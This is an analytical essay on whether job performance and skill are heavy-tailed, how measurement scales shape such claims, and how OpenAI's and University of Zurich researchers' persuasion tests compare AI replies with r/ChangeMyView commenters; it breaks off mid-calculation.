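Beck and colleagues also presented data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations. Measures that came closer to meeting the seven conditions fitted a normal curve better. Beck and colleagues concluded that large departures from normality are in many cases an artefact of measurement.

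Joo and colleagues describe one example, the number of publications by industrial-organisational psychologists who don't yet have tenure and work in departments with research-oriented doctoral programmes. A normal curve can describe these counts, although publications were among the most lopsided data in the 2012 study. The psychologists have similar jobs and are at similar career stages, but Joo and colleagues point out that such departments also generally dismiss people who publish too little, which makes those who remain more alike. The example shows that output in a selected group can be close to normally distributed, but it is weak evidence about everyone who tries to become a researcher.

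The second condition partly decides the result in advance, because a measure that adds up many loosely related behaviours tends to produce a bell curve, whatever the distribution of each behaviour. Such a measure may be a sensible way to judge an employee whose job has many parts, but it is less suitable for finding out whether a few people are far better than everyone else at one of them.

### Why ratings look normal

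Managers' ratings are the most common evidence that job performance follows a normal curve. *Evaluating Indicators of Job Performance* (Chambers, 2016), a doctoral dissertation, compared several measures of job performance. Managers' ratings fitted a normal curve best, while objective measures and combinations of objective and subjective measures fitted an exponential curve best.

This could mean that behaviour is normally distributed and results are not, as Beck and colleagues would expect. But rating systems can also create a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis left out samples that relied only on supervisors' ratings because organisations often instruct raters to follow a bell curve or train them not to be too lenient or severe. A manager using a scale from one to five also can't record that one programmer is ten times as productive as another.

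Marritt, an economist who works with personnel data, used a simulation to show that ratings can look normal even when the workforce isn't. He assumed that ability in the general population follows a bell curve. Each year, a simulated company hired 200 of 1,000 applicants using a selection procedure that correlated 0.40 with ability. It also dismissed the bottom 5% and tried to keep its best people, though some left anyway. After five years of perfectly accurate ratings, the company's distribution of ability was lopsided, with few people at the low end.

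Marritt then added random error to the ratings so that noise made up about half of their variation, a level he took from research on how well raters agree. The noise hid the real shape, and the ratings looked roughly normal again. His simulation shows that bell-shaped ratings are weak evidence that ability in a workforce is normally distributed. It can't show how ability is distributed, because he assumed a distribution to build it.

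### Which jobs have longer tails

Aguinis and colleagues moved from asking whether output is normally distributed to asking when it isn't. They assembled 229 datasets covering about 625,000 people. Most came from the 2012 study, but they added data on film-makers, bank tellers, call-centre staff, typists, factory workers and others. They attributed long tails to cumulative advantage, in which a small early success brings more opportunities to succeed again. For example, a footballer who catches more passes is thrown more of them, even if he becomes no faster.

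They expected certain features of a job to strengthen or weaken this process. For each dataset, they measured how closely the output followed a power law and correlated the result with five features:

| Feature of the job or the measure | Effect on the fit to a power law | Strength of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output has a low ceiling, for example because each unit takes a fixed time | Worse | 0.72 |
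| A few people can take resources or opportunities from the rest | Better | 0.67 |
| Past output makes further output easier | Better | 0.50 |
| Workers decide for themselves how to work (autonomy) | Better | 0.44 |
| The work requires much processing of information (complexity) | Better | 0.15 |

The correlations with the power law's exponent, which measures how heavy the tail is, were weaker, between 0.07 and 0.31. The correlation for complexity was not statistically significant, so a complex job doesn't necessarily have a heavy tail. The ceiling on how much the best workers can produce seems to matter more.

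Among 219 sales representatives at a call centre, calls per hour were close to normally distributed, and the busiest representative made 1.9 times as many as the median one. Revenue per hour varied more, with the highest at 6.7 times the median. Each call takes time, which puts a ceiling on how many anyone can make, but a $1,000 sale may take no longer than a $100 sale.

Aguinis and colleagues point out that five of the representatives earned more than $500 an hour, about 20 times as many as expected under a bell curve. This is good evidence against a bell curve but not for a power law, because about four would have earned that much under an exponential curve with the same average.

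Their method can't show which curve is right. It fits a power law to every dataset, including customer-service ratings of bank tellers that range only from 75 to 100. About 100 of the 229 datasets have an estimated exponent of exactly 3.50, which looks like an artifact of a limit in the fitting program. In more than half of the 54 research fields, the goodness-of-fit test gives a p-value below 0.10, a common cutoff for rejecting a power law. Aguinis and colleagues acknowledge that they use "power law" loosely, for any distribution in which a small elite clearly dominates.

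Cumulative advantage is also an interpretation of the correlations, because the researchers had only final totals and could not observe the careers that led to them. To check whether the tails came from mixing beginners with veterans, they adjusted American football statistics for players' age or year at college. The average exponent after adjustment was 4.54, compared with 3.36 for the full collection. A higher exponent means a lighter tail, but the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted average ran from 3.07 to 6.01, so the effect of experience remains uncertain.

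### Seven curves instead of two

Joo and colleagues reanalysed the same 229 datasets with a method they call "distribution pitting". They chose seven curves, sorted them into four families, and matched each family with a process that could produce it.

| Family | Process that could produce it | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential tail (exponential, or power law with an exponential cutoff) | People add output at different rates, and the fastest may have diminishing returns | 171 (75%) |
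| Symmetric or potentially symmetric (normal, Poisson, Weibull) | Quotas, standards or selection make people more alike | 19 (8%) |
| Lognormal | Early output and the rate of later output multiply each other | 13 (6%) |
| Pure power law | A few people have sudden, very large increases in output | 5 (2%) |
| Undetermined | – | 21 (9%) |

In each sample, Joo and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of curves by calculating how much more probable the data are under one curve than under the other. They eliminated a curve if it lost any comparison by a margin that chance alone would produce less than 10% of the time. When several curves survived and one was a special case of another, they kept the simpler one. If several still remained, they preferred a curve that can take only a few shapes, such as the exponential, to a flexible one, such as the lognormal.

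On artificial data with a known distribution, this procedure identified the right curve 91% of the time, compared with 58% without the second tie-breaker. Real output may follow none of the seven curves, though, and the second tie-breaker counts against the lognormal whenever the data can't separate it from a less flexible curve. For agricultural researchers, neither the direct comparisons nor the first tie-breaker singled out one curve, and the second tie-breaker selected the power law with a cutoff. In anthropology and astronomy, the direct comparisons were enough to select that same curve. The figure of 75% for exponential tails therefore depends partly on the tie-breakers, and the lognormal may be the right curve for more than the 13 samples assigned to it.

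The result against the pure power law is more secure. Both tie-breakers favour the pure power law, since it is simpler than the version with a cutoff and less flexible than the lognormal, yet it won in only five samples. In one of these, demography, the average researcher had 1.6 articles and the most prolific had 62.

Only 18 of the 229 samples (8%), those best fit by a lognormal or pure power law, have a clearly heavy tail in the strict sense, though a Weibull distribution can also have one, depending on its parameters. A power law with an exponential cutoff fit best most often, in 113 samples. This distribution behaves like a power law up to some level of output and then falls faster.

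How much the best people dominate under this curve depends on where the cutoff begins. In two of Joo and colleagues' examples, the top 10% produce 64% and 92% of the total, compared with 33% for an exponential curve. The best people in such a field can be far ahead of the 99th percentile. The cutoff matters when someone extrapolates to people rarer than any in the data, and it makes a top score thousands of times the 99th percentile much less plausible.

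### Where the tails are heavy

The next table uses nine of the datasets collected by Aguinis and colleagues. For each dataset, it compares the best person's output, as a multiple of the median, with the multiple that would be typical in a group of the same size if output were exponentially distributed.

| Output | People | Best ÷ median | Typical ratio on an exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per minute, typists | 43 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
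| Units assembled, electrical-fixture workers | 40 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| Calls per hour, call-centre staff | 219 | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| Revenue per hour, the same staff | 219 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Times elected, US House of Representatives | 8,976 | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| Money raised in two weeks, university fundraisers | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |
| US box-office revenue, film directors | 704 | 44 | 10.0 |
| Career points, NBA basketball players | 3,932 | 58 | 12.5 |
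| Articles in top journals, agricultural researchers | 25,006 | 60 | 15.1 |

Film revenue is among the best-supported cases of a heavy tail. In a group of 704 directors, the top director's revenue was 44 times the median. If revenue followed an exponential distribution, the top director would exceed 14 times the median in only about one such group in 20. Citations to scientific papers are another strong case, at least among the much-cited papers that Newman studied.

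The number of research articles published per person also has a long tail, in data covering almost half a million people in 54 fields. It is less certain how far the tail extends, because a lognormal curve and a power law with a cutoff both fit much of the data. The samples also combine people who published one article as students with professors who run large laboratories.

Heavy tails are well supported for what athletes achieve over a career but doubtful for how well they play in a given year. Career totals have very long tails, but they combine scoring ability with the number of seasons a player lasted. Over a single season, the tail of the distribution of the hockey players' goals fell off faster than an exponential curve.

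Awards are also doubtful evidence of a heavy tail, because the samples contain only nominees, and a sample from the top of a profession would be skewed even if talent across the whole profession were normally distributed. In politics, the evidence points away from a heavy tail. The record for the US House is almost exactly what an exponential distribution would give, and several lists of sitting members fit a normal distribution better than a power law.

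Routine manual and clerical work shows no sign of a heavy tail. The fastest typist was 1.4 times as fast as the median typist, and the best assembler produced 1.6 times the median. These samples are small and several decades old, but a limit on how fast hands can move would produce the same pattern today. Where managers' ratings are the only measure of performance, the shape of the distribution is unknown, because the ratings would probably look normal whatever the true shape was.

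Sales and fundraising are the closest of these occupations to persuasion, but their performance distributions have different shapes. Revenue in the call centre was roughly exponentially distributed. Among the 101 fundraisers, the best raised 20 times as much as the median, far more than expected from an exponential distribution. Over only two weeks, though, a single large donation could account for much of that gap.

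## Whether the tail comes from skill or from the way it is measured

Film revenue and citations have heavy tails, but they measure output, which depends on markets and luck as well as ability. The abilities behind them may be much more alike. Tests of ability avoid part of this problem, but the shape of their score distributions depends on how the designers turn answers into scores.

### Rescaling a test without moving anyone

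Suppose scores on a test follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The designers then replace every score *x* with e^((x − 100)/15). Everyone's rank stays the same, but the new scores follow a lognormal distribution with a σ of 1, which is heavy-tailed.

| Percentile | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 100 | 1.0 |
| 84th | 115 | 2.7 |
| 97.7th | 130 | 7.4 |
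| 99.87th | 145 | 20 |
| 99.997th | 160 | 55 |

The step from 145 to 160 is as large as the step from 100 to 115 on the old scale, but 20 times as large on the new one. An AI system at the 99th percentile scores 135 on the old scale and about 10 on the new one. A person who scores 160 on the old scale therefore seems slightly ahead of the system on that scale, but more than five times as good on the new one.

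The same holds for any change of scale that preserves order. If *g* always gives a larger result for a larger input, then a person's score *x* is below the AI system's score *s* exactly when *g*(*x*) is below *g*(*s*). The same people score below the system before and after the change, so every percentile stays the same. The designers could turn a heavy-tailed set of scores into a bell curve, or produce a Pareto curve with an α of 2 by giving a person at percentile *p* (written as a fraction) the score (1 − *p*)^(−1/2).

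### What each kind of scale allows

Whether one scale is more correct than the other depends on what the numbers stand for. A British scientific committee spent seven years debating whether human sensations such as loudness could be measured. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, and he classified scales by which changes to their numbers leave them equally valid. He wanted researchers to use only statistics that don't depend on the choice between equally valid scales. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates this principle with length, which can be measured equally well in inches or centimetres.

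Three of his scales matter for comparing AI systems with people. (On the fourth, the nominal scale, numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts.)

| Scale | Changes that leave it equally valid | Example | What one can say about a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that preserve order | Hardness of minerals | The best person is ahead of the AI system |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | The best person's lead over the system is twice the system's lead over the median person |
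| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, duration, counts | The best person scores three times as much as the system |

Percentiles and medians are meaningful on all three scales. Averages and standard deviations require at least an interval scale. Stevens thought most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, and that averages calculated from them were wrong to the extent that the steps between scores were unequal. He didn't want to ban such calculations, because they often led to useful results, but he advised caution about the conclusions.

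Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to using Stevens's classification as a guide for designing statistical software and argued that it ignores decades of progress in data analysis. Their objection concerns which methods analysts should use, so it doesn't affect the arithmetic above, which shows that ranks alone can't determine the size of a gap.

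The shape of the IQ distribution, for example, is a convention. Macmillan's *Standardized scoring of Wechsler IQ tests* explains that the makers of the Wechsler tests assume that intelligence follows a bell curve and convert raw scores so that the results do too. *Meaning by Norm?* points out that it is circular to then cite the scores as evidence that intelligence is normally distributed. Stevens considered intelligence tests to be ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. An IQ of 195 for the best person alive therefore mostly restates that they rank first among 8 billion people, and doesn't show how much better they think than someone with an IQ of 135.

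The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence has a similar limitation. It compares two gaps, which requires an interval scale. But the project derives the gaps from percentiles, so they measure only how rare a performance is among people.

Counts seem safer because nobody can relabel 60 articles as six, but they may still only rank people by skill. Stevens classed counts as ratio scales, but *S. S. Stevens Revisited* objects that right answers differ in size, so a count of them has no more than ordinal status. In the earlier proofreading example, the count is a ratio scale for errors found but only an ordinal scale for skill at finding them. A person who finds 39 of the 40 errors has found six more than a person who finds 33, but those six may be so well hidden that finding them takes far more skill than finding all the others.

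### How modest differences in skill become large differences in output

Even when output has a clear unit, a large gap in output can come from a small gap in ability. One reason is that abilities multiply. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, Shockley (1957) found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. He suggested that publishing a paper depends on about eight factors, including finding a good problem, working on it effectively, knowing when to stop and writing well. If output is the product of the eight, a researcher who is 50% better than a colleague at each produces 1.5^8, or about 25 times as much, and one who is 63% better at each produces about fifty times as much.

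Such researchers need not be extremely rare. Suppose that the factors are unrelated and lognormally distributed, and that someone 50% better than the median on a factor is one standard deviation above it on the logarithmic scale. Output then has a σ of 1.15, and about one researcher in 430 produces at least 25 times the median. Few of them are 50% better on every factor, since a large advantage on some can make up for a small one on others.

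Whether this counts as heavy-tailed skill depends on which skill one means. In Shockley's model, the capacity to publish papers is heavy-tailed, although no single factor varies much. On a test of writing alone, the more productive researcher would score only 50% higher.

Markets can also enlarge differences by rewarding rank. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen observed that several mediocre performances don't add up to one outstanding one. If a recording costs almost nothing to copy, a slightly better singer can serve nearly the whole market. In *Stardom and Talent* (2005), Adler summarises this view as saying that stars are more talented than other artists, but that the differences in success are far greater than the differences in talent.

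Talent is hard to infer from book sales. Daniel and Todd (2021) report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 1% of successful bestselling authors stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median author in that group. A reader commented that such an author is probably not 25 times as talented, and that the author and the marketing team may be only a little better in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Adler disagrees with Rosen more fundamentally and thinks that stars can emerge even among equally talented artists, because people enjoy discussing music with others who know it and so benefit from listening to whoever is already popular.

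### The same songs in eight worlds

A hit happens only once, so sales figures can't show how often the same song would have failed. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this by creating several versions of the same market. They invited 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs by different bands, rate them and download any they liked.

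Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Salganik and colleagues randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. They measured a song's quality by its popularity among the participants who couldn't see the counts.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. A song's market share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

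Because the songs and the kinds of listeners were the same in every world, differences in a song's success between worlds could not come from its quality. Salganik and colleagues concluded that Rosen's explanation is incomplete, since some of the extra success of popular songs came from people following each other. Their measure of inequality doesn't show whether the tail was heavy in the strict sense, and it covers the success of songs rather than careers. But they expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics add to it.

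### How much of a scientist's success is stable

Chance should partly cancel out over many works, so studying whole careers can help separate luck from lasting differences between people. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years and found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any paper in between.

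If every paper's impact were a draw from the same distribution, the most productive physicists would differ from the rest only in having more draws. That model didn't fit the data, because some physicists had consistently higher impact than others with equally many papers. Sinatra and colleagues therefore wrote the impact of a paper as

impact = *Q* × *p*

where *Q* is fixed for each scientist and *p* is luck, which varies from paper to paper and has the same distribution for everyone. Both are lognormal. The variance of the logarithm is 0.21 for *Q* and 0.93 for luck, so *Q* explains only about 18% of the variation between individual papers.

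By the lognormal formula, a paper at the 99th percentile has about 12 times the impact of the median paper, while a physicist at the 99th percentile of *Q* has only 2.9 times the median *Q*. The highest *Q* among 2,887 physicists would typically be about five times the median.

Luck matters less over a longer record. Averaging the logarithm of impact over 20 papers cuts the variance due to luck to a twentieth, and *Q* then explains about 82% of the differences between scientists. Sinatra and colleagues also found that *Q* was generally stable between the first and second halves of a career, and that ranking physicists by *Q* identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) extended the same model to films, music and books and found that it fitted well.

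A stable difference may reflect something other than ability. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if *Q* reflected a scientist's education or institution, and their sample leaves out people who quit early. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that *Q* may not be needed. Researchers copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists, according to studies of repeated misprints. An extended model of random copying could also produce scientists with many highly cited papers.

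In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) measured the impact of programmers' projects by how many other software packages came to depend on them. They then calculated how the similarity in impact between two projects by the same person varied with how far apart the projects came in that person's career. A lasting personal factor should keep even distant projects similar, whereas momentum from one success should fade. The lasting factor accounted for about a fifth of the persistence in their main analysis, and the rest behaved like momentum. They probably underestimate the lasting factor, because they kept the many projects with no measurable impact. They call this factor "positional advantage" rather than ability, since how people judge code on the platform also depends on who wrote it and where the author lives.

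### When the top performers are not the most able

If early success makes later success more likely, the people with the most extreme results may be less skilled than those just below them. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu (2012) showed this with a game of many rounds. *we should follow those who finish* (2012) reports that the most skilled players ended up in a second tier of reliable performers, while many in the first tier had been lucky early or had taken large risks that paid off. Denrell and Liu considered extreme success or failure "at best, only weak signals of skill".

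An exaggerated version shows why. Suppose 1,000 skilled players each have a 90% chance of winning any round, regardless of their earlier results. Another 1,000 players have a 50% chance in the first round, and every later round repeats their first result, perhaps because the winners get all the resources. After 50 rounds, about 500 of the less skilled players have won every time, compared with about five of the skilled players, since 0.9^50 is roughly 0.005. Most skilled players have won about 45 rounds. Someone who picked only players with perfect records would almost always pick less skilled ones.

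Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a related effect in a model without rewards for early success or any link between skill and risk-taking. The average skill of the people who survive repeated selection in this model can rise at first and later fall.

The source of the tail matters when choosing which people to compare with an AI system. An evaluator who recruits the salespeople with the highest revenue may get those with the best territories. If the system beats them in a controlled test, more skilled salespeople with lower revenue might still beat it. The problem is smaller where results depend little on earlier results, as in a long series of chess games from the same starting position.

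### From heavy-tailed output to a distant top

A common argument about AI systems and the best people runs as follows:

1. Output in a field is heavy-tailed.
2. Heavy-tailed output comes from heavy-tailed skill.
3. If skill is heavy-tailed, the best people are far ahead of those at a high percentile.
4. Therefore an AI system at a high percentile is still far from the best people.

Whether output is heavy-tailed depends on the field. Film revenue clearly is, but typing output clearly isn't. Psychologists still dispute how well such measures of output represent job performance.

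We can't generally infer heavy-tailed skill from heavy-tailed output, since markets and luck can both produce a heavy tail from modest differences in ability. In physics, the gap between the median and the 99th percentile is about four times as large for papers as for scientists. But skill could still be heavy-tailed. Daniel and Todd note that known predictors of performance, such as general mental ability, are compatible with either a heavy tail or a bell curve. They guess that predictable differences between people are heavy-tailed in many complex tasks whose results can vary by several orders of magnitude, but they call this debatable and find the usual arguments for it "often too quick".

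Even if skill is heavy-tailed, the gap between the 99th percentile and the best person depends on how heavy the tail is. The lognormal curve for *Q* is heavy-tailed in the strict sense, yet the best of 2,887 physicists would typically have only 1.7 times the *Q* of someone at the 99th percentile. Under a Pareto curve with an α of 2, the ratio would be about 6.5.

The argument also holds only if the percentile and the tail describe the same quantity. OpenAI's percentiles for persuasion compare single forum replies, whereas many of the heaviest tails are in totals over years or whole careers. A system that writes replies no better than a good commenter's can still write millions of them, so its rank for one reply is a poor guide to its rank for total output.

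An AI system at the 99th percentile may well be far behind the best people. Establishing this requires comparing the system directly with them on a scale that has a unit.

### When output is what matters

One reply is that the cause of a heavy tail often doesn't matter. A film studio that wants an AI system to replace its most successful director cares about revenue, even if much of it comes from luck.

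The cause still affects what the system would have to do to match the director. If Shockley's factors multiply, a system that is excellent at seven of them and useless at the eighth produces nothing. If the market rewards rank, a system slightly worse than the best person may earn very little, while a slightly better one may take most of the market. If luck made the difference, a system as skilled as the director would be as likely to produce a hit as the director is with the next film, and that chance may be much lower than past revenue suggests.

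A person can also add less than their output suggests. Another reader of Daniel and Todd's article asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times as much for a researcher with 1,000 times the citations. If the second-best researcher would have made nearly the same discovery, the best one added little despite getting most of the credit.

### What a claim of being "far beyond" people needs

An evaluator can use ranks alone to show that an AI system is better than everyone, but showing that it is far beyond everyone requires a unit whose size people can judge without knowing how the scores are distributed, such as an hour of work or a patient cured. Elo ratings can also work, because a difference in rating corresponds to a chance of winning.

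Some scales have a clear unit but still don't measure the size of an improvement. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) rates tasks by the share of the world's population that could do them, with each level rarer than the one below by a fixed factor. It treats the levels as ratio scales in Stevens's sense. Because the unit is rarity, a system that moves up a level can do something fewer people can do, but that task may be only slightly harder.

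Even with a good unit, the size of the gap depends on what one counts. Suppose the best human proofreader finds 97 of 100 errors and an AI system finds 99. The system finds 2% more errors than the proofreader and leaves a third as many. A publisher that pays for each corrected error would consider the system barely better, while the publisher of a handbook of drug doses, where any remaining error could injure a patient, would consider it three times as good.

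## AI compared with commenters on a debating forum

People can judge directly whether a comment has changed their mind. Users of r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum OpenAI used to test o1, publicly record when one has, which makes the forum a convenient place to compare how persuasive AI systems and people are. OpenAI placed its models at about the 80th to 90th percentile of human replies there, while in an experiment, University of Zurich researchers placed an AI system at the 99th percentile of the forum's users. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the two groups counting different things.

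### Deltas and the people who earn them

On r/ChangeMyView, a user called the original poster opens a discussion by stating an opinion. In OpenAI's example, the opinion is that guests should take off their shoes by default. Every direct reply has to challenge at least part of the opinion. If a comment makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta" (∆), and the forum displays how many deltas each user has earned.

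Commenters on a debating forum are volunteers, and nobody tests their skill. They decide which posts to answer and how hard to try, so one may spend an hour on a carefully sourced reply while another types a sentence on a phone. The human baseline is therefore made up of people who enjoy arguing online. They may well argue better than the average adult, but few of them are likely to persuade people for a living.

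Most comments don't earn a delta. *Analyzing Persuasion Strategies of Debaters on Social Media* (Wiegmann, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2022) covers 13,254 users who had each written at least ten direct replies by September 2017. About 80% of them had never earned a delta, about 10% had earned one with fewer than 5% of their replies, and about 10% had done so with at least 5%.

Longer comments earned deltas more often, which suggests that effort matters. Practice seems to matter less, since the number of comments a user had written barely correlated with their success rate (0.02). But the number of comments correlated strongly with the number of deltas (0.72), so a user with many deltas may simply have written a lot.

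### How OpenAI tested its models

OpenAI describes five steps:

1. Collect existing posts from the forum.
2. Collect "existing persuasive human responses" to serve as the baseline.
3. Prompt the models to write replies that try to persuade the original poster.
4. Show human evaluators a post with either a human or an AI reply, and ask them to rate its persuasiveness from 1 to 5 using a rubric.
5. Collect 3,000 of these evaluations and compare the scores.

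OpenAI then estimated the chance that a random AI reply was rated more persuasive than a random human reply. The estimate was about 80–90% for each of the four models tested (GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview and o1-mini). Anything above 95% would have counted as "clear superhuman performance". The evaluators rated how persuasive a reply seemed to them, not whether it changed their minds or the original poster's.

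It is unclear which human replies the models had to beat. The second step mentions "persuasive" replies, which could mean only those that earned a delta, but the definition of the result refers to a "randomly selected human response". The difference is large because only about 3% of direct replies on the forum earn a delta. If OpenAI used only those replies, its models beat successful arguments at least four times out of five, but if it used all replies, most of the comments they beat had not earned one.

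The five-point scale may also have made the superhuman mark impossible to reach. Suppose the evaluators gave 10% of the human replies a 5. A model whose replies all received a 5 would tie with those and win the other 90% of comparisons. Even if OpenAI counted each tie as half a win, the model would score 95%, and the mark requires more than that. Without the distribution of ratings, readers can't tell how close the models were to the highest win rate the scale allowed.

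OpenAI's other conclusion, that o1 didn't outperform "top human writers", is harder to trace to a test. OpenAI doesn't explain who these writers are, and none of the four tests it describes has a separate group of them. Besides the forum test, there was one in which people chose between short political messages by two OpenAI models, and two in which a model tried to get GPT-4o to donate money or say a secret word. The conclusion may be a judgment based on the forum results, but OpenAI didn't measure how far o1 was from the best writers in any of these tests.

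### Why 82% isn't the 82nd percentile

Statisticians call OpenAI's figure a probability of superiority, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of another. OpenAI wrote that it can be "roughly interpreted" as the percentile that AI models attain relative to humans. If there are no ties, the figure is the average of the AI replies' percentiles among the human replies. That average is usually lower than the percentile of an average AI reply, because a very strong reply can rank only a few percentile points above the average one, while a weak reply can rank dozens of points below it.

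The normal distribution makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose that human and AI replies both have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, and that the average AI reply is *d* standard deviations above the average human reply. The difference between two random replies then has a standard deviation of √2, so

probability of superiority = Φ(*d* / √2)

percentile of the average AI reply = Φ(*d*)

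where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that is less than *z* standard deviations above the mean.

| Probability of superiority | Lead of the average AI reply (*d*) | Its percentile among human replies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50th |
| 80% | 1.19 | 88th |
| 82% | 1.29 | 90th |
| 88% | 1.66 | 95th |
| 90% | 1.81 | 96.5th |
| 95% | 2.33 | 99th |

On these assumptions, the average reply from a model at 82% is at the 90th percentile. OpenAI's mark of 95% corresponds to the 99th percentile, so it is much stricter than "95th percentile" suggests. The average reply from a model near the top of OpenAI's range would already be above the 95th percentile.

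Both figures depend only on ranks, so the table also holds for lognormal scores, or for any others that an order-preserving change of scale would turn into two normal distributions with equal spread.

Equal spread is a stronger assumption, because replies from one model given one kind of prompt may vary less than replies from thousands of people. If AI replies varied half as much as human ones, a probability of superiority of 82% would put the average AI reply at the 85th percentile of human replies, and 95% would put it at the 97th.

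Disagreement between evaluators, by contrast, pulls the probability of superiority towards 50%, because a harsh evaluator may give a good AI reply a 2 while a generous one gives a poor human reply a 4. If half of the variation in ratings came from the evaluators rather than the replies, a result of 82% would mean the average AI reply was really at about the 97th percentile.

### Comments and commenters

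OpenAI wrote that its models were within the "top ∼ 80–90% percentile of humans", but it compared individual comments rather than people. A person who has written 500 comments is 500 times as likely to appear in a random draw of comments as someone who has written one. The draw also includes careless replies by people who can do much better.

Ranking people by their average comment would probably have put the models higher. A person's good and bad comments partly cancel out, so averages differ less from person to person than single comments do. Suppose half of the variation in persuasiveness is between people and half is between comments by the same person. An AI system whose average reply is at the 90th percentile of comments would be at about the 97th percentile of people, ranked by their long-run averages.

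Ranking people by their best work could put the models lower. A random comment or a person's average comment is the wrong comparison for testing whether a model can out-argue someone who is really trying. For that test, an evaluator would have to give people a reason to try, such as a prize for the most persuasive reply.

### The University of Zurich experiment

The Zurich researchers used real deltas instead of evaluators' ratings. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how they posted AI-written comments on the forum from November 2024 to March 2025. They didn't ask users for consent and told them only afterwards. After public protests, they decided not to publish the full study.

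They randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system:

- **Generic.** The models saw only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalised.** The models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another language model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned.** A version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies.

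For every post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content before it went online, typically about 15 minutes after the post. The success rates therefore measure the whole procedure rather than a model's first draft. A person would probably also do better by drafting 16 replies and posting the best one.

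To rank the three versions among people, the researchers calculated individual users' success rates in the year before the experiment. Their "all users" group consists of people who had written at least 30 comments in that year. The "experts" among them had also earned at least 30 deltas before the year began.

| | Success rate (95% confidence interval) | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
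|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% (13–25%) | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 17% (12–23%) | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned | 9% (5–14%) | 88th | 75th |
| Human comments | 3% (2–3%) | – | – |

The researchers concluded that language models can surpass "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness". This doesn't hold if the best people count as a benchmark, since by the researchers' own percentiles about 0.6% of all users and 1.8% of experts had a higher success rate than the personalised version.

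They also wrote that this version was approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI, citing the ladder of AGI levels by Morris and colleagues. On that ladder, "Expert" starts at the 90th percentile, and the last level before "Superhuman" starts at the 99th. But Morris and colleagues measure percentiles among skilled adults, and the forum's experts are the closer match to that population. The personalised version was at the 98th percentile among those experts, which is still the Expert level.

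The human rates are an imperfect standard. The correlations that Wiegmann and colleagues found suggest that people with many deltas have them partly because they wrote many comments. Still, the expert group does seem more persuasive than the rest, because 25% of its members did better than the community-aligned version, compared with 11% of all users. People can also choose to answer posts on familiar topics, which should help them, whereas the researchers assigned posts to the system at random after removing those that required knowledge of events since 2023.

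Replying quickly could have helped the AI system, since earlier research cited by Wiegmann and colleagues found that people who reply early tend to be more successful. But the Zurich researchers report that their results held after they adjusted for the time between a post and its comments.

Deleted posts are a bigger concern. The system commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. If unconvinced posters were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates in the table are too high. This probably can't explain the whole advantage, because even if none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the three versions together would have succeeded on about 7% of posts, more than twice the human rate.

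### Comparing the two results

The Zurich system wasn't necessarily more persuasive than the models OpenAI tested, even though 99 is much higher than 80 to 90. The success rates can be converted into a probability of superiority by assuming that a poster awards a delta whenever a comment's persuasiveness exceeds a fixed level, and that persuasiveness follows bell curves of equal spread for human and AI comments.

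Human comments succeeded 2.7% of the time, which puts the level needed for success 1.93 standard deviations above the average human comment. Personalised AI comments succeeded 18% of the time, which puts the same level only 0.92 standard deviations above their average. The average personalised AI comment is therefore about one standard deviation better than the average human one, at the 84th percentile of human comments. A randomly chosen personalised AI comment has a 76% chance of being better than a randomly chosen human one.

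By this estimate, the same system beats a random comment 76% of the time and has a higher success rate than 99% of users. It would fall well short of OpenAI's 95% mark but easily pass a 95th-percentile threshold for people. The estimate is rough because posters surely differ in how willing they are to change their minds, but it shows that counting people instead of comments can produce a gap this large without any difference in persuasiveness.

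### How luck spreads out success rates

Individual success rates on the forum are noisy because deltas are rare. Suppose every user had the same true success rate of 3%. The chance that someone with ten comments would earn at least two deltas is

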